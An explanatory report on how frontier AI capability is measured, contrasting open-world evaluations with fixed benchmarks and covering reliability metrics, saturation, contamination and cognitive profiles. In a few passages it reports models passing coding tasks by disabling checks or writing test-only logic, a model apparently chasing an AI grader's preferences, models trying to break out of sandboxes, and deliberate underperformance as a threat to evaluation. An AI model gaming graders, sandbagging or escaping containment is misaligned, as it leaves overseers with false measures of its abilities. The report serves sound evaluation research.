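# Open-world evaluations and fixed benchmarks as measures of frontier AI capability

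## What the two kinds of test are

Developers, governments and outside researchers use two broad kinds of test to find out what AI systems can do. In a fixed benchmark, evaluators give every system the same tasks under the same conditions and score the results by a rule set in advance. In an open-world evaluation, they give a system one long, messy task, usually from real life, let it try once or a few times, and judge it mainly by closely studying what it did.

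SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of problems from real software projects. The system under test writes a patch (a change to the project's code), which counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who coined the term "open-world evaluation", wanted to know whether an AI system could build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Benchmarks like SWE-bench don't test this, because it involves forms, policies and reviewers that the system doesn't control.

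### Terms

Most of the systems in question are agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments to reach a goal with limited human input. A language model that talks to an airline customer, looks up the booking and changes it is an agent. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the App Store experiment, the scaffold was OpenClaw, which let the model use a command line and a browser and kept it running for days. Scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. They use the word "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, records its calls and grades its work, while ARC Prize,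 the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, uses it for the scaffold.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes the model a worse aid to a doctor.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. According to the newsletter essay *BYOB*, this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Scores levelled off after GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, although the same models kept making double-digit gains elsewhere.

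Contamination means that a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them, or that the system can find them online. OpenAI found a bad case in SWE-bench Verified, a vetted version of the coding benchmark. *BYOB* reports that three leading models, given a task's number and a brief hint, could each reproduce the original fix from memory, down to the variable names and comments.

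Reward hacking means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task it is meant to measure. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, call this "grader gaming". Their logs show that some models passed coding tasks by switching off checks in the code or by adding logic that served only the tests. NIST points out that agents make the problem worse, because a system that can write and run its own code has many more unintended ways to pass.

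Evaluators catch much of this through log analysis, which is reading the record of an agent's actions and reasoning to find out how it succeeded or failed. For example, only the log lets them distinguish an agent that understood a bug from one that copied the fix from the project's later history, since both may submit the same working patch and get the same score.

### Average performance, best case and reliability

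A claim that an agent "can" do something may be based on any of three measures. Average performance is the share of tasks in a set that the agent completes, usually with one attempt at each. Best-case performance is what it can do with ample budget, good tools and help getting past incidental obstacles. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the same task.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success at every task in a benchmark, independently on each try. Its average score is 60%. If it gets five tries at each task and a task counts as solved when any try succeeds, a measure called pass@5, its score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If a task counts only when all five tries succeed, a measure written as pass^5, the score falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A second agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 60% on all three measures. The two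 agents would tie on a leaderboard of averages, but the difference between them would matter to anyone choosing an agent to handle refunds unattended.

Evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, Kirgis and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task by dividing the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. They then average over tasks. With five runs and k = 5, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

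Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure that would not simply rise with accuracy. They define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The first agent above would score 0.04 in the long run and the second would score 1. They also use "reliability" more broadly than most, to include whether an agent copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

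Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which tests customer service. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the two years, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Still, it is enough to show that rising average accuracy is poor evidence of rising reliability.

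Best-case performance is harder to express as a formula. Pass@5 gives an agent more tries under the same conditions, whereas the best case in Kapoor and colleagues' sense also allows a person to remove obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) or a crashed server. They care about the best case because it gives early warning of what many agents may soon do cheaply, even if an agent can do it today only at great expense and with some help. Such tests are rare because they are expensive. An Anthropic researcher's project to have Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into software a computer can run, cost about $20,000, and the App Store experiment cost about $1,000. Nobody will repeat those several hundred times to get an average. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a single success shows a task is feasible but is little guide to how a typical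 attempt would go. They suggest that evaluators who can afford it also report success per dollar, or pass@k for a large k.

### Five levels and five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues place evaluations on a gradient with five levels.

| Level | Examples | What evaluators judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn questions | MMLU, GPQA | The answer, often multiple-choice | Users rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model |
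| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | A free-form reply | Short exchanges only |
| Outcome-only agent benchmarks | SWE-bench, WebArena | Whether the agent completed the task | No view of how it did so |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's Time Horizon, transcript analysis at the UK AI Security Institute | The outcome and the agent's route to it | Predefined tasks in a closed environment |
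| Open-world evaluations | The App Store experiment, the C compiler | The whole run, in detail | Hard to reproduce or to compare across agents |

The first four rows are fixed benchmarks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives its result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Even this measure is already saturated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

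The steps between levels are uneven. Adding log analysis to an agent benchmark keeps the tasks the same and changes only how closely people examine the agent's work. Moving from there to an open-world evaluation changes the setting, the task and the method of judging at once, so when an agent does well on the benchmark and poorly in the open world, it can be hard to tell which change was responsible. The gradient is also not a ranking. In the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor and colleagues say they do not regard open-world evaluations as categorically more informative than benchmarks.

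To decide whether a given test counts as open-world, they look at five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent work in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox (a closed environment built for the test)?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another, or minutes to hours?
- Number of tasks: is there one task, or a handful that people can inspect closely, or a large suite?
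- Human intervention: may people step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test, or do they only set things up?
- Method of evaluation: does the verdict come mainly from in-depth log analysis or from a single aggregate number?

The classification depends on the overall pattern across the five dimensions, and no single one is decisive. The App Store experiment is easy to classify because it falls on the open-world side of all five, but many other tests are harder to place.

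### Borderline cases

OpenAI assembled GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, and had industry experts grade the results by hand. Most published scores come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models work through the tasks with a command line and web access, and blind comparisons between pairs of results produce an Elo rating, as used in chess. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 220 tasks, one attempt at each, and a panel of judges. A rotating panel of three AI models replaced a single model judge in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

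Kapoor and colleagues think that GDPval with expert graders closely resembles an open-world evaluation, and that GDPval-AA looks more like an outcome-only agent benchmark. The first comparison seems to overstate the resemblance. Replacing a model grader with a human expert makes the test more like an open-world evaluation only in how the work is graded, and only partly, because the experts mostly assess the finished work and not the logs. The test is still a suite of many tasks outside any live workplace. Under the definitions above, both versions are fixed benchmarks, and the choice of grader matters because it determines whose idea of good work the score reflects.

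Claude Plays Pokemon is hard to classify for the opposite reason. In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began a livestream in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the video game Pokemon Red. A video game is clearly a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues class the project as open-world because it was a single task, it ran for a long time, people intervened, and observers judged it qualitatively. However, their own survey of such projects lists the human role in the Pokemon run as set-up only, which casts doubt on the claim that people intervened. Without intervention, the project still fits the open-world category on three of the five dimensions. Viewers also learned more from watching the model spend some 80 hours stuck in one part of the game than they would have from a completion percentage. The open-world label is therefore defensible, but applying it takes considerable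 judgement.

Unlike Pokemon, Anthropic's security work on the Firefox browser took place in a real setting. Agents searched the browser's code for vulnerabilities, mainly to get them fixed rather than to measure the agents. Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project as an open-world evaluation only if the people running it systematically and publicly documented the agents' role, including which parts human experts did. This requirement is sensible because a list of bugs found by a mixed team of people and agents is weak evidence of AI capability unless outsiders can tell what the agents contributed.

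Some designs may end up between the two kinds of test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points to Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Epoch AI expects more tests like it, perhaps as repeated case studies. Repeating a test would restore some of the comparability that a single run lacks.

### Realistic benchmarks and targeted benchmarks

A benchmark can be realistic and still be fixed. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, gives every agent the same 100 tasks drawn from everyday work. The requests are short, and the workspaces are untidy, full of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents running on the leading models fail to finish about four in ten tasks on average.

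A targeted benchmark gives up realism to isolate one ability, such as memory or learning a new rule. For example, Epoch AI's EBR-bench has a model play the same long, campaign-style board game repeatedly to test whether it improves with practice. Epoch AI says that models so far are not bad at the game from the start but show little if any sign of learning.

ShellBench is more useful than EBR-bench for deciding whether to give an agent the office expenses. If the agent fails on ShellBench, though, it may have misread a receipt, lost track of the request or mishandled the spreadsheet, and you can't tell which from the score alone. A poor result on EBR-bench points to a specific weakness in learning, provided the board game isolates learning, which is a question of construct validity. But you can't tell from that result how much the weakness would matter in the accounts department.

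Two theses about these tests are in dispute. The first is that only tests run under conditions close to actual use capture what a system can do in the real world. This goes further than Kapoor and colleagues, who present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. The second is that targeted benchmarks show what a system is missing. Its supporters think researchers should draw up a cognitive profile, which compares a system's results on each of several abilities with those of a human sample. They would then look for cognitive bottlenecks, which are weak abilities that hold down performance on many tasks even where the others are strong. A person could hold a moderate form of both theses, since watching an agent fail at a job doesn't necessarily show why it failed. The theses conflict over how to judge general capability, the ability to do the range of cognitive work that people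 can do. Supporters of the first would count the real jobs a system completes, while supporters of the second would look for the abilities it still lacks.

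## The argument that fixed benchmarks mislead in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can overstate or understate how well an AI system would perform in real use, and that readers can't tell which from the score alone. Critics of benchmarks usually argue only that scores overstate performance.

These complaints are mostly about different quantities, so both can be true of the same agent. Suppose an agent scores 60% on a coding benchmark. That score may be too high as a forecast of how often the agent will satisfy a software team, because the team's requests are vaguer than the benchmark's. It may also be too low as a measure of what the agent could do with a hundred times the budget and someone on hand to restart a crashed server. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

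### Why scores can be too high

To turn a task into a benchmark, evaluators must specify it precisely and write a rule that can grade it automatically. Kapoor and colleagues argue that these requirements also make the task ideal for training. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in building a model, the model tries a task many times, a program scores each try, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark provides both the task and the scoring program. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, also supports this kind of training.

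Keeping the test questions secret only partly helps. A developer who has never seen them can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The score then shows how well the model handles that kind of question, and may be a poor guide to anything else. Benchmarks also leave out much of what complicates real work, such as incomplete instructions and unexpected events. Evaluators can simulate some of these complications in a sandbox, but only the ones they think of in advance.

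Some reports from practitioners fit this account. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did well on published benchmarks, but the blogger thezvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative. thezvi thought the model was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would like, which might not match what the user wanted. Neither report is strong evidence, because Armadin sells security testing and the reactions a blogger happens to see are not a representative sample.

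The argument also has a gap, because developers can optimise for a task without making scores on it misleading. The scores overstate ability only if the training fails to carry over to the work people care about. In mathematics, training on problems with checkable answers seems to have carried over very well. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers were delighted five years ago when a model scored 55% on a test of simple arithmetic problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Because answers in mathematics are right or wrong, models could learn from their mistakes, and by 2023 OpenAI's best model could easily solve the problems on that test. In autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved several hundred open problems, which have no answer key to memorise.

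The main question is whether this also happens where success is hard to check, for example when a client gives a muddled brief or an app reviewer objects to a privacy policy. Answering it takes studies that compare benchmark scores with results in real use, which Kapoor and colleagues' arguments can't replace.

### Why scores can be too low

Benchmarks average over many attempts, so evaluators can't spend much on each one. Kapoor and colleagues think this holds scores down, since agents often get further on real tasks with a larger budget. They also object that an agent capable of a task can fail it because of an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit, or a refusal under its developer's policies. Scores on web benchmarks have depended partly on how often agents encountered CAPTCHAs.

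An average score can also make a striking ability look like a weakness. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had a single internal model attempt about 4,000 open problems in mathematics, mostly with one standard prompt. The model produced 372 families of results, roughly one for every eleven problems, and a score of about 9% would look dismal on a leaderboard. Yet by one ranking, the results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in the field.

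A missing tool can hold back a system's score more than a shortage of attempts does, as seems to have happened on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs by models of the GPT-5 generation. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of these was a problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent reached 49% in half as many runs and solved 14 problems that no other model did. Epoch AI's explanation is that ChatGPT Agent was the only model with a web search tool.

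Many of these faults come from how people usually run benchmarks, and evaluators can correct them without giving up fixed tasks. They can raise the budget, supply missing tools and report the best of many attempts alongside the average. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model for abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons, it included a version without the usual safeguards, so that evaluators would not mistake refusals for inability. For each automated test, it reported the highest score any version achieved.

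Kapoor and colleagues reply that such repairs are slow. Many flaws are discovered only when a more capable model finds a shortcut that nobody foresaw. The benchmark's maintainers then have to release a new version, which can take months, and rerun older models on it if they want to keep comparing them with newer ones. In an open-world evaluation, dry runs can expose some of these problems in advance, and a person can fix others as they arise. Kapoor and colleagues add that as sandboxes become more elaborate, using the real environment can be more efficient than imitating it. This is convincing for shops and app stores, but much less so for mathematics, where there is little to imitate.

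### How fast fixed benchmarks fill up

Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, began as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. The record then rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

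GPT-6 Astra took a test that was, in one respect, easier than the one its predecessors took. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more in June 2026. Even a correct answer loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise in scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI then used for scoring. Even if it had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems and lost the marks to wrong keys, it would have had 30 of the 41 that remain, or about 73%.

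Leaked answers don't seem to explain the rise either. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the shared problems and 50% of the private ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, a difference that Epoch AI says is not statistically significant. These checks predate GPT-6 Astra, and they can't detect training on problems that merely resemble the test.

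Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, also became dated quickly. In spring 2026, Kapoor and colleagues listed it with SciCode, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Pro among the benchmarks that systems had yet to saturate. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed three of those four, including Humanity's Last Exam, as legacy evaluations. The firm's main index now uses a version of the exam called HLE-Diamond. A firm can retire a test for reasons other than saturation, so this is weaker evidence than the FrontierMath scores.

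Saturation shows that a hard benchmark may be useful at the frontier for only a year or so. It doesn't show that scores were inflated, since a system that has mastered a subject will also get full marks. A saturated benchmark can still measure cost and reliability, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and evaluators can also build new fixed benchmarks for that purpose.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of that drop comes from compounding, since a system that is right 97% of the time will get four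 answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The same compounding affects a user who relies on the model all day.

### Complement or replacement

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-world tests should complement benchmarks. They expect a benchmark to be a useful proxy for progress, not a perfect one, and they suggest using open-world runs to find tasks for new benchmarks. Their thesis is weaker than the claim that only deployment-like tests count, which would leave benchmarks no role in measuring progress.

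In Axios, Slater comes close to the strong thesis for cybersecurity. His company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public benchmarks in the field were "totally saturated" and "useless", and he thinks evaluators are far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. But he wants better benchmarks, with longer attacks, a measure of how much effort they take, and environments that resemble real company networks. Evaluators should not test an agent by letting it attack a real hospital, so a realistic imitation is often the closest thing to deployment that they can responsibly use. Slater warns that even this is getting harder, because models try to break out of the sandbox.

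Kapoor and colleagues' reasons don't support the strong thesis. They show that scores can differ from real-world ability in either direction, but not that scores carry no information. Open-world runs also have some of the same faults. Human help can make an agent look more independent than it was, and an agent with internet access may find a ready-made solution instead of working one out. Evaluators may also choose a task that suits the agent.

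AI systems had recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but Adamczewski and Bloom thought these one-off successes fell short of a systematic study. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, they built a fixed benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five systems worked on the problems without human help, each with a budget of $300 per problem. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

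At that budget, testing one system costs at most $20,400, about as much as the C compiler project. The benchmark lets evaluators compare systems on problems that mathematicians want solved. It is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis, because it is fixed and success on it is also success in the real world. Its useful life is limited, because once someone publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it.

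Defenders of benchmarks also argue that they help the research community coordinate. The statistician David Donoho called shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of success in machine learning. Kapoor and colleagues explain that researchers anywhere can develop a method on their own, try it on the common task and win the field's attention if it works. Open-world evaluations lose most of this benefit. Kapoor and colleagues accept the loss because they think standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks poor measures at the frontier. Donoho's point is a good reason to keep benchmarks, but it doesn't refute the claim that scores mislead, since a whole field can work towards the wrong target.

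Changes in the environment are a more direct problem for open-world tests. The internet keeps gaining code and hints, so an agent that attempts last year's task may do better only because there is more to look up. Benchmarks that need internet access, such as GAIA, have the same problem. Fixed tests can change too, as the FrontierMath corrections show, but Epoch AI can list the problems it changed, while nobody can list all the changes to the internet.

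### What a handful of runs can show

Kapoor and colleagues also concede that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than they differ from another agent's.

If an agent attempts a task once and succeeds, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because an agent with that success rate would still succeed on its first try one time in forty, the usual cut-off for a result too surprising to accept. If an agent fails twice in two runs, the interval runs from 0% to 84%, since an agent that succeeds 84% of the time will fail twice in a row about one time in forty. If two identical agents that succeed half the time get one run each, there is a 50% chance that one will succeed and the other will fail, and any ranking based on that difference would be due to chance.

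A benchmark does much better on this count. If an agent scores 50% on 200 tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. The margin grows with fewer tasks. GPT-5 Pro set its record on Tier 4 by solving one more of the 48 problems than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant. The margin of error also covers only chance, so a score may be precise even if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

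Best-case results are hard to interpret unless the evaluators also say how many attempts they made, including any they abandoned. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each run has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

The usefulness of a 5% success rate depends on how much harm the failures do. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can throw away nineteen bad ones and keep the twentieth, and a burglar's accomplice can similarly try every door on a street. But a hospital filling drug orders can't tolerate that many failures, because a wrong order can harm a patient.

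### Floors and ceilings

Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations reveal the "upper bound" of what agents can do. They mean best-case performance, but the phrase is easy to misread, because a success establishes only a lower bound on an agent's capability. The App Store experiment shows that an agent can get a simple app published with very little help, but not how complicated an app it could have managed.

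People who worry about dangerous capabilities often need an upper bound, meaning evidence that a system can't do something. In early 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better evaluations and asked for reliable "upper bounds" on what agents can do within a given budget. It also wanted tests that could rule serious risks in as well as out. To rule a risk in, evaluators need a test so demanding that a system that passes it could very probably cause the harm.

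To rule out a risk, evaluators need a different kind of test, one that any system with the dangerous capability would pass, and the model has to fail it. Suppose any system that can design a new pathogen can also correct a routine laboratory protocol. If a model can't correct the protocol, it can't design the pathogen. Easy tests are therefore better for ruling capabilities out, and hard tests are better for ruling them in. The inference also depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. If they gave it too little money, left out a tool or failed to notice that it was underperforming on purpose, its failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability.

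Developers can't use a saturated benchmark to rule out further capabilities. Once a model can correct the protocol, its developer can no longer conclude that the model is unable to design the pathogen, but also has no proof that it can. Similarly, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended up to 60 hours because the model failed so few tasks.

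Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, which reports its test results, states that it "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". That left Anthropic with performance trends, which it calls highly noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which it calls subjective and not necessarily reliable. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

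Kapoor and colleagues cite the system card in support of open-world evaluations, but such evaluations would have given Anthropic only part of what it needed. One clear success could have shown that the model had a worrying capability, but failures would have shown much less. An agent has to fail 72 out of 72 runs before the exact 95% interval excludes a success rate of 5% or more. For a single task, that many runs would cost about $72,000 at the App Store experiment's price of about $1,000 a run, and $1.4 million at the C compiler's price. Log analysis can make a few failures more informative, especially if the agent keeps failing at the same step for the same reason. Evaluators would still have to show that a better scaffold or a larger budget wouldn't get it past that step.

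## Tests that measure one cognitive ability at a time

An agent organising a conference over two weeks might book two speakers into the same slot on the ninth day. The mistake alone doesn't show which ability was missing, but short tests can help identify it. An evaluator could test the agent's memory by telling it about a booking and asking about it in a new session the next day, or test whether it can read a timetable by showing it one and asking who speaks at ten o'clock.

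Knowing which ability fails matters because agents with the same success rate can need different repairs. Suppose a job requires five abilities. If each of an agent's abilities works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent will finish 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of such jobs. A second agent, with four perfect abilities and a memory that works 59% of the time, will do equally well. Perfecting the second agent's memory would let it finish every job, while perfecting one of the first agent's abilities would raise its success rate only to 66%. The second agent's memory is a cognitive bottleneck, which its score on whole jobs doesn't reveal.

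### An exam for general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) present an exam in which each test measures a single ability. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. They base their list of skills on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who know the meanings of many words also tend to know many facts, so psychologists treat both as signs of one broad ability that includes narrower ones. Almost all the main intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

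The exam has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a paragraph | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
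| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding an item to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

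Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's points among narrower abilities and usually award them for passing a threshold. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on questions about everyday physics and above 80% on questions about everyday morality. If it gets 84% on the physics questions, it earns nothing. For induction, they use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern. A system gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two for scoring higher. It can earn these points twice, once with the patterns described in words and once with pictures.

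The exam is looser than a fixed benchmark because it specifies tasks and lets anyone grade a system on them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Passing a named dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient, and graders should reword the questions to catch memorised answers. This flexibility should keep the exam useful for longer than a single dataset, but two careful graders may give the same system different totals.

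The thresholds also cap the score in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the open problems that OpenAI's models have solved since would not raise its successors' scores. GPT-5's total of 57 is therefore the number of points it earned out of the 100 on this list, not a percentage of a person's intelligence.

Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. The tests cover material that includes facts about fictional people, the plot of a short story, a user's stylistic preferences and a multi-step procedure. The evaluator presents the material, gives the system two days' to a week's worth of other experience, and then asks about it in a new session with external tools turned off. A new session is needed because the system could look back at the text in the original conversation, which would test its working memory instead. A model that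 learns only during training and from the text in front of it will start each session with no memory of the last. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck of current models.

These scores are out of date. On the definition's official website, Hendrycks and colleagues give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would be a mistake to use the 57 as an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Two more recent sources suggest that the weakness in memory persisted after GPT-5, though neither reran the exam. In Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, models showed little if any sign of learning from repeated play. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) surveyed methods for giving language models a lasting memory and concluded that the memory still sits largely outside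 the model.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

It isn't clear what a person would score on the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks describe a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, which many well-educated adults can't do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that existing efforts, including this exam, lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

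Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. Executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues included them because a system may have every basic faculty and still be poor at combining them.

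They propose a protocol with three stages. First, evaluators test the system on a broad suite of tasks, which should meet five requirements:

- Each task targets a specific ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness.
- Developers can't see the test items in advance.
- An independent third party audits the tasks and the results.
- The tasks range from easy to hard for people, since some things that people find easy are hard for AI systems.
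- The tasks for each faculty differ in structure and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In the third stage, evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

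Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. The researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

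Most people would score below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be higher, but it would still be a minority. A system's below-median score on one faculty is therefore weak evidence that it is less capable overall than a typical person, though it is a good reason to look for tasks that the system will fail.

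Burnell and colleagues published only hypothetical profiles, using three imaginary systems and made-up human scores. Real profiles would have been very hard to produce, since they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks are public and so open to contamination. Google launched a competition on Kaggle, a data-science platform, for people to design tests of five abilities, according to *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the company's blog post introducing the framework.

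Some later work uses only part of the taxonomy. *Gubernaut* (2026), a preprint about software that regulates an AI agent's behaviour, claims to have measured the software's effect on two of the ten faculties, metacognition and executive functions. It describes several others as properties of the underlying model and states that its method can't produce a capability profile.

### Building a test for one ability

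In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes Turn Bench, a set of games that won the competition's prize for executive functions. zxsimon wanted the games to have few possible moves, little to master and a clear winning strategy that depended on the ability under test. Chess is a poor choice by this standard because winning takes many skills at once, but a chess puzzle that requires only a single tactic comes closer.

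In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a player with good executive functions should notice this and switch plans. Some models noticed the change but didn't switch. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that the farm had been a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it started, and kept building. This behavior would not be visible in a record of wins and losses alone, so log analysis is useful for small tests as well as long ones.

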